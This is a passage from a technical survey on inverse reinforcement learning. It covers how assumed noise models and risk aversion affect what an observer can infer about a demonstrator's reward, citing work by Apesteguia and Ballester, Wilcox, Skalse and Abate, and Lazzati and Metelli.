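For an expert with $\beta=0.02$, the sure 40 has a utility of 27.5 and the gamble has a utility of 21.6. The difference is 5.9, so the expert takes the sure 40 with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.59})$, or 64%. For a second expert with $\beta=0.077$, the utilities are 12.4 and 6.5. The difference is again 5.9, so the probability is also 64%. Yet the first expert values the gamble as much as a sure 28, while the second values it only as much as a sure 9.

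The table also shows two other ways to add noise. One applies the softmax rule to certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that are worth as much to the expert as each option. The other divides utilities by the difference between the best and worst outcomes' utilities, then applies the softmax rule with a noise level of 0.1.

| Risk aversion $\beta$ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Sure 40 chosen: noise on expected utility | Noise on certainty equivalents | Noise on rescaled utility |
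|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 28 | 64% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.038 | 18 | 68% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.077 | 9 | 64% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 56% | 97% | 99% |

With noise on expected utility, the probability that the expert takes the sure 40 peaks at 68% and then falls towards 50% as $\beta$ grows. It falls because the utility function flattens, which shrinks all the differences relative to the noise, even though the expert's preference for the sure amount does not weaken. An observer who fixed the noise level at 10 and saw the expert take the sure 40 every time would estimate $\beta$ at 0.038, the value that makes that behaviour most likely.

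Small samples make this worse. A frequency of 64% over 100 choices has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and every $\beta$ from 0.014 to 0.13 predicts a frequency within one standard error of it. If the noise level is also unknown, any $\beta$ above about 0.008 can fit the 64% exactly. For example, $\beta=0.2$ fits with a noise level of 4.2.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that this problem is general. They consider any two gambles where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. If the two expected utilities have independent errors with the same distribution, then above some level of risk aversion, greater risk aversion makes people more likely to choose the riskier gamble. The result holds for exponential utility and for power utility, $x^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$, where a larger $\rho$ means more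 risk aversion.

The turning point can be low enough to matter. In one of their examples, a person chooses between 5 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. With power utility, the person prefers the sure amount once $\rho$ exceeds 0.19, but the probability of taking the gamble starts to rise again at $\rho = 0.75$.

### Three ways to restore the order

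Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is to put the error in the risk attitude. In their random parameter model, the expert's risk aversion varies from choice to choice, and the expert always takes the option that is best at its current level of risk aversion. In the example, the expert takes the sure 40 whenever the current $\beta$ exceeds 0.008, so a higher average $\beta$ always makes the expert more likely to take it.

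This model lacks the main benefit of softmax. In it, someone choosing between a certain 40 and a certain 50 would never take the 40, whatever their risk aversion, so the observer learns only that they prefer the 50. Real people sometimes take the worse option, and Apesteguia and Ballester allow for this by adding a small chance that the choice is reversed.

They compared the models on 7,928 choices that 253 Danish adults made between gambles. The next table gives the estimates of $\rho$, first with the noise level estimated for each group and then with it fixed at the value for the full sample.

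| Group | Error in utility | Error in risk attitude | Error in utility, fixed noise | Error in risk attitude, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.47 | 1.87 | 0.71 | 1.92 |

With errors in utility and a fixed noise level, the most cautious fifth appear hardly more cautious than everyone else. Nobody knows these people's true risk attitudes, so the gap between the models doesn't show which is right. But the sensitivity to the noise level suggests that the utility model is fitting differences in caution as differences in noise.

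Wilcox found a similar pattern in another experiment, in which 53 people each made 500 choices. People with higher estimated risk aversion appeared to have much less noise. The logarithm of their estimated precision, $1/\nu$, rose by about 4.24 for each unit of $\rho$. The slope of power utility at an amount $x$ is $x^{-\rho}$, so these estimates are what one would expect if people were about equally consistent once their utility functions were rescaled to have the same slope at $e^{4.24}$, or about 69 pounds. The pattern therefore need not mean that cautious people choose more carefully.

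Wilcox proposes removing this dependence on scale by dividing the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst available outcomes. This "contextual utility" produces the last column of the first table. Wilcox motivates it with perception experiments in which people confused the same two tones more often when they heard them among a wider range of tones. Under contextual utility, if two people choose with equal precision between gambles that have the same three outcomes and equal average payoffs, the more risk-averse person is always more likely to take the safer gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this does not always hold for gambles with more than three outcomes.

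The remaining approach is to add noise to certainty equivalents. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, defend it for exponential utility, and for other utility functions when one of the options is certain. They show that it fails for power utility when both options are risky. They propose instead to calculate how much one would have to add to each option to make it as good as the best option, and to add the noise to these amounts.

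Keffert and Schweizer also argue that more risk aversion should not always mean more consistent choices. Suppose two lotteries both pay nothing half the time. Otherwise, one pays 50 and the other pays 20 or 80 with equal chance. With exponential utility, the difference between their certainty equivalents is 0 at $\beta=0$, 2.4 at $\beta=0.02$, 1.1 at $\beta=0.077$ and less than 0.1 at $\beta=0.2$. A very risk-averse expert cares almost only about the chance of getting nothing, which is the same for both. This expert can reasonably choose almost at random, and such a pair is a poor test of risk aversion.

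Assuming the same noise level for everyone squeezed the expected-utility model's estimates of individual risk attitudes from the Danish data into a narrow range. Letting the noise level differ between people brought most of these estimates into line with those from other models.

### A second question removes the ambiguity

The two experts who take the sure amount 64% of the time would choose it at different rates if it fell to 20. The expert with $\beta=0.02$ would take it 37% of the time, and the one with $\beta=0.077$ would take it 59% of the time.

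The observer does not even need to know the noise level. Let $L_{40}$ and $L_{20}$ be the log ratios of choosing the sure amount to choosing the gamble in the two questions. Then

$$\frac{L_{40}}{L_{40}-L_{20}}=\frac{U(40)-\tfrac12U(0)-\tfrac12U(100)}{U(40)-U(20)}.$$

The noise level cancels in the ratio, as would any constant multiplying $U$. The ratio is 0.54 for the first expert and 2.70 for the second. It always rises with risk aversion because, by a theorem of Pratt that Wilcox also uses, a more risk-averse person values earlier gains more relative to later ones. With known rewards and exponential utility, two exact frequencies therefore identify both $\beta$ and $\nu$.

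If the unit of reward is unknown, part of the ambiguity remains. Multiplying all rewards by ten, dividing $\beta$ by ten and multiplying $\nu$ by ten leaves every probability unchanged.

### Where the noise enters decides what it reveals

Where the noise enters matters even more when the reward is unknown. In the earlier example, outcome A had a reward of 100, and the expert found outcome B as good as a 63.2% chance of A. Errorless one-off choices fit either a risk-neutral expert for whom B has a reward of 63.2 or an expert with a square-root utility for whom B has a reward of 40.

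Suppose now that the expert makes errors when choosing between certain outcomes. If noise affects expected utilities, the explanations still predict the same frequencies, since they share the same composite $u$. If it affects certainty equivalents in units of reward, with a noise level of 50, they do not:

| Choice | Risk-neutral, B worth 63.2 | Square-root utility, B worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 68% | 77% |
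| B over nothing | 78% | 69% |

The errors would then reveal the reward, and the lotteries would reveal the utility function. But this treats consistency of choice as a measure of strength of preference, and a sceptic could object to it as Arrow and Savage objected to other such measures. Frequencies of 77% and 69% would rule out softmax noise on expected utilities, because the lotteries place B 63.2% of the way from nothing to A on the utility scale. They would not prove that the scale the noise acts on is the expert's reward.

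Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an argument for putting the noise on expected utilities. The argument starts from a conflict between softmax and expected utility theory. Suppose an expert with a noise level of 10 chooses between two actions each worth 50. Softmax's entropy bonus raises the value of this choice to $50+10\log 2$, or about 56.9, but expected utility theory values a random draw between two prizes worth 50 at 50.

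Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the usual axioms of expected utility to randomness in the environment and a different set to the expert's choices. The second set requires better actions to have higher probability, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference between their values. A further axiom links an action's probability to the value the expert would lose if the action were removed. With at least three actions, these axioms imply the softmax policy and the entropy bonus. The 6.9 is then the value of being able to choose. An observer who overlooked it would overestimate the rewards that follow such a choice.

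These axioms measure value on the expected-utility scale, so they do not justify adding noise to certainty equivalents when utility is curved. They also leave the noise level free, because that scale has no natural unit. They therefore do not imply that a mildly and a strongly risk-averse expert should have the same noise level, as the 64% example assumes. When there are only two actions, choice rules other than softmax also satisfy the axioms.

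Pitis presents the axioms as a guide to designing agents rather than a description of people, and notes that they work badly when some options are near-duplicates. If the gamble in the example appeared twice under different names, the expert with $\beta=0.02$ would take the sure 40 only 47% of the time. An observer who counted the two copies as one option would estimate $\beta$ at 0.007.

### Can behaviour alone separate a planner from its reward?

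All these models restrict how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without such restrictions. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. The observer sees only the policy, and very different pairs of planner and reward produce it:

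- A perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the expert does.
- A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the expert's policy, with any reward at all.
- A planner that does the opposite of what the true planner would do with each reward, with the true reward multiplied by −1.

For the driver who stays far behind the erratic car, the last pair describes someone who wants to crash but chooses actions that prevent it. More data, even from new environments, cannot exclude these pairs, because each can reproduce the expert's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simple explanations does not help. A short addition to a program that computes the true pair produces the others, and some of them are probably simpler than the true pair.

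The pairs $(r,U)$ and $(\varphi\circ r,\,U\circ\varphi^{-1})$, which one-off choices cannot distinguish, are a mild case of the same problem. The identification results for sums of rewards and for spectral risk measures are consistent with the argument because they allow only certain planners. For instance, requiring $U$ to be increasing excludes the driver who wants to crash. But the restriction has to come from a source other than the behaviour, such as the belief that people generally prefer more money to less.

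One response is to learn the planner from cases where the reward is known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a neural network that learned how simulated people plan. They also tried a version that started by assuming the demonstrator is close to optimal. Chan and colleagues report that the benefit over assuming softmax errors was very limited, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network being more brittle than exact planning.

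Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by planning exactly and telling the observer which bias the expert had. They tested eight departures from rationality, including softmax errors, short-sightedness and optimism, in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight, the observer could infer the reward better from the biased expert than from a rational one, at some strength of the bias. The eighth, based on prospect theory, transformed each reward separately, so the expert still rationally maximised a reward, but a different one.

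Optimism helped most in identifying the reward. An optimistic expert in this model overestimates the chance of good outcomes, much like a risk-seeking one. In a grid with a dangerous hole between two rewards, a rational expert moved away from the hole whichever reward was larger. An optimistic expert risked the hole to head for the larger reward, so its choice showed which one was larger. A known risk attitude can therefore make the reward easier to identify.

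In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove similarly under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and the observer learned about half of what there was to learn about the reward.

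These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed softmax errors, the inferred reward could be worse than a guess based on no behaviour at all. An observer who knew the right type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than that. But the experts were all simulated, and Chan and colleagues did not estimate the bias and the reward together.

Another approach limits the size of the errors without assuming how they arise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator's expected return is at most a given amount $\epsilon$ below the best possible. They keep every reward that satisfies this for all demonstrators. With enough varied demonstrators and accurate bounds, the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator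 is nearly optimal. They also construct cases where their error bound becomes arbitrarily small, but a softmax-based method with a separate noise level for each demonstrator still has a constant error.

This method could allow for some risk aversion without modelling it. Someone who always takes the sure 40 gives up 10 in expected return compared with the gamble, so the true reward stays in the set if $\epsilon$ is at least 10. But the same $\epsilon$ also admits a risk-neutral expert for whom the sure option is worth 50, and the method provides no way to choose between the two explanations.

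## What goes wrong when a risk-averse expert is treated as risk-neutral?

Assuming risk neutrality does little harm if the aim is only to copy the expert in the environment where the expert acted. In the first driving example, the risk-averse drivers hung back, and so did a risk-neutral driver with an extra cost of 20 for closeness, so a robot that minimises average cost with that penalty will hang back too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any expert who takes one fixed action in each state, there is a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour.

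But the robot can copy the expert only as well as it can plan. Skalse and Abate note that in complex environments it is often impossible to find the optimal policy, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. For example, a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action gives braking slightly late the same score as ramming the car in front.

Copying also fails if the expert's choices depend on past reward, as they did for 10 of the 15 players of the climbing game. A risk-neutral planner never needs to track past reward, so it will usually produce a policy that ignores it. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem in which the best policy that ignores past reward falls 0.5 units of expected utility short of the optimum.

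One-off choices are the other harmless case, even when the probabilities change. An observer who assumes risk neutrality learns the composite $U\circ r$ and treats it as the reward. An expected-utility expert maximizes the expected value of this composite, so the observer correctly predicts the expert's choice between any new lotteries over the same outcomes. The same holds for the mountaineer who cares only about the final state after a fixed number of steps.

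### A reward that cannot be added up

The learned reward causes problems when it has to be added up. In the earlier example, the expert has a square-root utility, and outcomes A and B have rewards of 100 and 40. The expert is indifferent between B and a 63.2% chance of A, so a risk-neutral learner assigns 100 to A and 63.2 to B.

Now the choice is between B on each of two days and A on one day with nothing on the other. Neither plan involves any risk. The learned reward totals 126.4 for B twice and 100 for A, so the learner picks B twice. The expert prefers A, because the true totals are 80 for B twice and 100 for A. More data on one-off choices would not help, since the learner has already learned the composite perfectly.

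The learner overvalues small rewards relative to large ones, and the error grows with repetition. The expert prefers $k$ copies of B to A if B is worth more than $100/k$, but the learner prefers them if B is worth more than $100/k^2$.

| Copies of B offered instead of one A | True rewards of B for which the learner chooses wrongly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 to 50 |
| 4 | 6.25 to 25 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 |

For example, if B is truly worth 1.1, the learner values it at 10.5 and prefers ten copies of B to one A. The expert would then get a total of 11 instead of 100.

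The learned reward is wrong here because the expert takes the square root of the total reward. An expert who took the square root of each day's reward separately would value choosing B twice at 12.6 and A at 10, so the learned reward would be right.

### A risk attitude that does not carry over

An expert who distorts probabilities can cause the learner to infer the wrong rewards even from one-off choices. Suppose the expert minimises CVaR at level 0.2, and a delay has a loss of 0.3 and a crash a loss of 1. A crash with probability $q$ has a CVaR of $q/0.2$ as long as $q$ is at most 0.2, so the expert finds a guaranteed delay as bad as a 6% chance of a crash. A learner that assumes the expert is risk-neutral therefore infers a loss of 0.06 for a delay, instead of 0.3.

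The learner then has to choose between a 10% chance of a delay and a 2% chance of a crash. The expert's risk-adjusted cost is 0.15 for the delay option and 0.10 for the crash option, so the expert accepts the chance of a crash. The learner compares average costs, which it calculates as 0.006 for the delay option and 0.02 for the crash option, so it accepts the chance of a delay. Because it attributed the expert's caution to an extreme dislike of crashes, it avoids them more than the expert would.

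A different set of observations produces the opposite error. Suppose a second learner sees only choices between small risks, where the expert finds a 10% chance of a delay as bad as a 3% chance of a crash. This learner correctly records 0.3 for a delay. The table compares both learners with the expert.

| Choice | Expert | Learner who saw certain delays (records 0.06) | Learner who saw small risks (records 0.3) |
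|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of delay or 2% chance of crash | crash risk | delay | crash risk |
| Certain delay or 20% chance of crash | delay | delay | crash risk |

The second learner has the correct reward but would still accept a one-in-five risk of a crash to avoid a delay. To the expert, that risk is as bad as a certain crash. Learning the correct reward is therefore not enough if the robot should be as careful as the person it acts for.

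As with the parcel couriers, no single cost of delay fits both kinds of choice. But each learner here had data on only one kind, so the mismatch could not show up in its data.

### Why no other reward would do

Skalse and Abate's work on the limits of Markovian rewards shows that, in general, the learner in the first example could not have picked a better reward that accounts for the expert's risk aversion and still adds up correctly. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened before.

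Their Theorem 2 concerns two Markovian rewards whose discounted returns are $G_1$ and $G_2$. Suppose the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order. Then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a \qquad\text{for some } b>0.$$

The theorem extends the earlier result about sums, which needed only two steps if the possible rewards filled an interval. Here there may be only a few possible rewards, but the process never ends, so there are enough different returns to determine the rewards.

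So no Markovian reward has a return equal to $U(G)$ when $U$ is one of the standard risk-averse functions. Skalse and Abate prove this separately for exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility. The learner must therefore get some of the expert's preferences wrong. If its reward ranks all guaranteed sequences as the expert does, its return is a linear function of the true one, so it predicts risk-neutral choices between lotteries. If it predicts the expert's choices between lotteries over some outcomes, as in the first example, it may misrank guaranteed sequences of those outcomes.

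Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount factor has to be at least 0.5. An example shows that the condition cannot be dropped entirely. With a discount factor of 0.1, each reward matters so much more than everything after it that the first difference between two sequences decides which is better. All sequences therefore have the same ranking whether the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 or 0, 0.6 and 1, although neither return is a linear function of the other. In practice, discount factors are nearly always above 0.5.

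The theorem also assumes that every sequence of states and actions is possible. If the environment is shaped like a tree, with only one route to each state, the state determines how much reward the expert has collected, and a Markovian reward can represent any $U(G)$. Suppose the expert has a square-root utility and can reach state S only after collecting a total reward of 16. S gives a reward of 9, which raises the utility of the total from 4 to 5, so the learner assigns S a reward of 1. State T gives a reward of 4 and the expert reaches it with a total of 0, so the learner assigns T a reward of 2.

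These rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly in the tree. But in a new environment where an agent can go straight to either state, the learner chooses T for its recorded reward of 2, while the expert would choose S because 9 is more than 4. Skalse and Abate give this dependence on the environment as a reason not to rely on the exception.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

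An observer's model of the expert is always somewhat wrong, so it would help to know which errors are harmless. In their work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate let $f$ be the model that the observer assumes and $g$ the process that really turns rewards into behaviour. The observer sees $g(r)$ for the true reward $r$ and finds a reward $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r)=g(r)$. They call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

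1. Every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r$.
2. The assumed model can produce any behaviour that the real process produces.
3. The observer would find an equivalent reward if the assumed model were true.
4. The two models are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Both definitions use expected return in a given environment.

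| Assumed model of the expert | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | none | none |
| Softmax | any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong noise level |
| Maximises reward plus entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

Skalse and Abate suggest prospect theory for future work but do not analyse risk-averse experts. However, their result for softmax (Theorem 56) covers every $g$, so we can apply it to risk aversion. The "best" actions in the table are those with the highest expected return, so risk aversion is harmless by this standard unless it changes which action the expert takes most often.

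In the earlier choice between a certain 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, an expert with exponential utility prefers the gamble if $\beta$ is below 0.008. An expert with $\beta=0.005$ would take the gamble more often, so the learner would correctly conclude that the gamble has the higher average. An expert with $\beta=0.02$ would take the certain 40 more often, and the learner would get the order wrong. If the certain amount were 45, the expert with $\beta=0.005$ would also prefer it to the gamble, and the learner would again get the order wrong. The theorem requires the condition to hold for every reward, so even mild risk aversion violates it.

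Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the learned reward will be used. The definition compares the choice implied by the learned reward with the choice a risk-neutral agent should make under the true reward. Someone who makes this choice thousands of times and wants the highest total should take the gamble, and would lose 10 on average each time by following the learned reward. A robot that makes the choice once on behalf of the expert with $\beta=0.02$ should take the certain 40, as the learned reward implies.

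### Transfer can fail for a risk-neutral expert too

Failures under new dynamics can occur without risk aversion. Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, none of the three standard models guarantees the right optimal policies after any change in the dynamics, even when the model is exactly right.

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance, and compare two rewards. The first gives zero in both states. The second gives 1,000 for reaching X and −1,000 for reaching Y. Both average zero, so a risk-neutral expert behaves the same under both. If the probability of X rises to 51%, the average under the second reward becomes 20, which could make this action the best one available. Larger values in the second reward would make the difference between the two averages as large as we like, however small the change in the dynamics.

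The distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the largest possible difference. If the dynamics change, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the expert's actions affect what happens next.

If the expert and the observer assume even slightly different transition probabilities, the error can be at least 0.5 on this scale. This applies to a risk-neutral driver who is wrong about how often the leader brakes. It does not apply directly to an expert who uses CVaR, because the probabilities such an expert acts on depend on the costs.

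In another theorem, Skalse and Abate show that slight changes in the expert's policy can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They explain that the proof relies on rewards that are almost zero everywhere. An expert with such a reward chooses almost at random, so a tiny change in its behaviour can reverse the apparent order of two actions. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them.

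These are worst cases, and the results are more hopeful under stronger assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the task. The loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch divides the loss by four, and a version of this result holds for any new dynamics. The paper also covers an expert whose noise level differs from the one assumed, and shows that this difference only rescales the reward.

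Mild risk aversion might fit this description, but strong risk aversion may not. In the example with delays and crashes, guaranteed delays imply a cost of 0.06, while small risks imply 0.3. No single reward close to the truth explains both, so the result gives no guarantee in this case.

The two failures at the start of this section would remain even if the observer resolved the ambiguities that come from rewards for particular next states and from changes to the discount factor.

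### Preparing for the worst candidate

If several rewards fit the data, one response is to choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose to define a loss for the intended use and to minimise the largest loss that any feasible reward would give. For planning under new dynamics $p'$, the loss of a policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ is

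$$\mathcal L(r,\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(r,\pi';p')-J(r,\pi;p'),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The robust policy is the one that minimises $\max_r \mathcal L(r,\pi)$ over the feasible set. The remaining worst-case loss measures how poorly the data suit the task. If it is too high, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

This protects against ambiguity within the assumed model but not against a wrong model. Their feasible sets for demonstrations all rest on the assumption that the expert cares only about expected return. The learner that saw the expert treat a certain delay as equivalent to a 6% chance of a crash would find only one feasible penalty for a delay, 0.06. It would choose the 10% chance of a delay and report a worst-case loss of zero, although the expert considers this choice worse by 0.05, or a twentieth of the penalty for a crash.

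The same principle works better if the feasible set contains pairs of a cost and a risk attitude. If the learner allows any CVaR level $\kappa$ from 0.2 to 1, the observed indifference implies a delay cost of $0.06/\kappa$, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.06. Choosing the possible delay could then be worse than choosing the possible crash by as much as 0.05, when $\kappa=0.2$, while choosing the possible crash could be worse by at most 0.017, when $\kappa=0.6$. A learner that had to pick one would therefore accept the chance of a crash, as the expert does, without knowing $\kappa$.

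Nobody seems to have built this extension. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it in one illustrative experiment.

### What the measured losses show

Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots with CVaR and gave ten demonstrations to several learning methods. The robots faced rare penalties. For example, HalfCheetah, a running robot, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it went too fast. Wu and colleagues also ran the methods on standard demonstrations without random penalties. The table shows each method's average return as a percentage of the expert's.

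| Method | HalfCheetah, cautious expert | HalfCheetah, standard | Hopper, cautious expert | Hopper, standard | Walker2d, cautious expert | Walker2d, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueDICE, which assumes risk neutrality | 36 | 41 | 29 | 88 | 54 | 59 |
| Direct copying of actions | 80 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 89 | 52 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 98 | 64 | 99 | 97 | 103 | 85 |

Wu and colleagues attribute ValueDICE's poor results with cautious experts to its assumption of risk neutrality. The standard tests, which have no random penalties, make this doubtful. ValueDICE falls short by almost as much in those tests on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. It does much worse with a cautious expert only on Hopper, but direct copying, which assumes nothing about risk, also does much worse there. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different demonstrations.

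In a more controlled test, they changed one part of their method at a time. On a scale where the worst version scores 0 and the full method scores 1, the version that matched only average returns, instead of the whole distribution, scored 0.22. This is better evidence that ignoring the spread of returns does harm, although the scale does not show the absolute size of the loss.

All of these tests, like the comparison of human drivers, used the environment in which the expert acted. The loss that matters most here occurs when a reward learned by wrongly assuming the expert is risk-neutral is used in an environment with new dynamics. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 still do not seem to have measured this loss.

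### Copying the distribution of returns

Return-distribution matching copies the expert's distribution of returns without inferring a reward or a risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the agent's distribution is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, their average returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, and their CVaR at level $\kappa$ differs by at most $\epsilon/\kappa$. An error of 0.01 in the distribution could therefore lead to an error of up to 0.2 in CVaR at level 0.05.

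They give two algorithms for a known reward:

- **RS-BC** is the method described earlier, which copies the expert's action frequencies. It does not need to know the dynamics.
- **RS-KT** uses known dynamics. It estimates the expert's distribution of returns from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program to find the policy that comes closest to it.

The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs grows with $H^2/\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. RS-BC needs more data because it has to learn what to do in each state.

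Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms in 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps, where the expert's choices depended on the past. The table gives the average distance from the expert's distribution of returns.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
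| Ordinary copying, ignoring past reward | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |

Ordinary copying stops improving because matching this expert requires a policy that depends on the past. When the expert's choices did not depend on the past, ordinary copying did slightly better than both new algorithms. With 300 states, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. The estimated distribution that RS-KT starts from had an error of only 0.008, so the error of RS-KT's final policy is at most about twice that.

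When the reward is unknown and the dynamics are known, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a number of demonstrations proportional to $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. They do not have a practical algorithm for computing the policy.

Because the method does not recover why the expert wanted those returns, it can fail under new dynamics even when the reward is known. Suppose an expert with a square-root utility takes a guaranteed 40 over an even chance of 100 or nothing, so its return is always 40. If a new environment offers a choice between a guaranteed 40 and a guaranteed 60, an agent that matches this return distribution will take the 40, while the expert would take the 60.

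Matching also goes wrong when the agent can no longer reproduce the old distribution. Suppose the new options are a certain 30 and an even chance of 20 or 70. The certain 30 is 10 away from the expert's distribution and the gamble is 25 away, so the agent takes the 30. The expert would take the gamble, which it values as much as a certain 41. A learner who had recorded $U\circ r$ for all these amounts and mistaken it for the reward would choose correctly in both cases, because each is a one-off choice.

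## Which environments or questions would reveal both?

An observer who has seen the expert in only one environment must guess how the expert would act in another. Watching the expert in a second environment can remove much of the guesswork, but only if the two environments differ in the right way.

### A second environment for a risk-neutral expert

For a risk-neutral expert with a known noise level, potential shaping is the only ambiguity. Shaping subtracts the expected potential of the next state, so it depends on the dynamics, and a shaped reward that fits one environment will usually fail in another. Cao and colleagues make this exact for an expert who has the same reward in two environments with different dynamics or discount factors. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ be potentials for the two environments, and suppose that

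$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[w(s')\mid s,a\right]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[\tilde w(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

can hold for every state and action only if at least one of the potentials is constant. The two policies together then identify the reward up to an added constant.

Suppose there are two rooms and two actions, staying and switching rooms. Both actions always work in the first environment, but switching fails half the time in the second. If both environments have the same discount factor, the equations for staying imply that $w$ and $\tilde w$ are equal in each room. The equation for switching then reduces to $\tfrac12\gamma\,(w_1-w_2)=0$, so the potential is constant and no shaping is possible. If switching failed only 1% of the time, the factor of ½ would become 1/100, and errors in the estimated policies would distort the inferred reward about fifty times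 as much. A second environment doesn't help if the expert's actions never affect what happens next, because the observer could add a different amount to each state's reward without changing any choice.

A deadline can replace the second environment. On the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward and the value of the final state, while on earlier steps the future matters more. If the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows the value of each final state, the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment where the expert can stay put at the start and reach every state within $d$ moves, a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough.

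Two environments also let the observer test whether the expert is risk-neutral. With 10 states and 4 actions, the two policies give 60 independent probabilities, while the reward has only 39 unknowns once the observer fixes the constant. If the expert is risk-neutral, the other 21 probabilities must be consistent with the rest. If not, the observer may find that no reward fits both policies.

An expert who never errs reveals less in each environment, so the observer needs more environments. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that suitably chosen environments identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. For example, one action could lead to outcome B for certain and another to outcome A with probability $q$, and the observer could vary $q$ until the expert switches actions. Unless the expert is risk-neutral, the switching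 point gives only the composite of reward and utility, as with any one-off choice.

### Finding the utility function when the rewards are known

Lazzati and Metelli use switching points to find $U$ when the observer knows the rewards. Their Proposition 4.5 assumes at least three states, two actions and two steps. If the observer sees all of the expert's deterministic optimal policies under every possible dynamics and reward, $U$ is identified.

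In the proof, one action gives a fixed return, and another gives a better return with probability $q$ and a worse one otherwise. When both actions are optimal, the utility of the fixed return is a weighted average of the other two utilities. The simplest design, a gamble between 0 and the highest possible return, $H$, is impossible. Each reward must lie between 0 and 1, and both results of the gamble include the same first-step reward, so they can't differ by $H$. The proof therefore starts with three overlapping questions. The table shows the answers for $H=2$, where the risk-averse expert has $U(x)=\sqrt{2x}$.

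| Fixed return | Gamble | Switching point if risk-neutral | Switching point if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 or 2 | 50% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 50% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 50% | 70.7% |

If the three switching points are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, then

$$U(1)=\frac{q_1q_2H}{1-q_2(1-q_1)-(1-q_2)q_3}.$$

This gives 1 for the risk-neutral expert and 1.41 for the risk-averse one. The observer can then find the utility of any other return from one more switching point. An error of five percentage points in $q_3$ would change the 1.41 to 1.49.

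Taken literally, the proposition requires infinitely many environments, because the observer has to try every probability for every return. If the expert never errs, the observer could instead keep halving the range that contains the switching point, which would locate it to within 0.1 percentage points after ten choices. Both methods require control over the dynamics, which an observer of ordinary behaviour does not have. The observer must also set the returns, which is possible with money but not with a reward that is still unknown. The proposition therefore identifies $U$ but not the pair of reward and utility.

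### Choosing the next question

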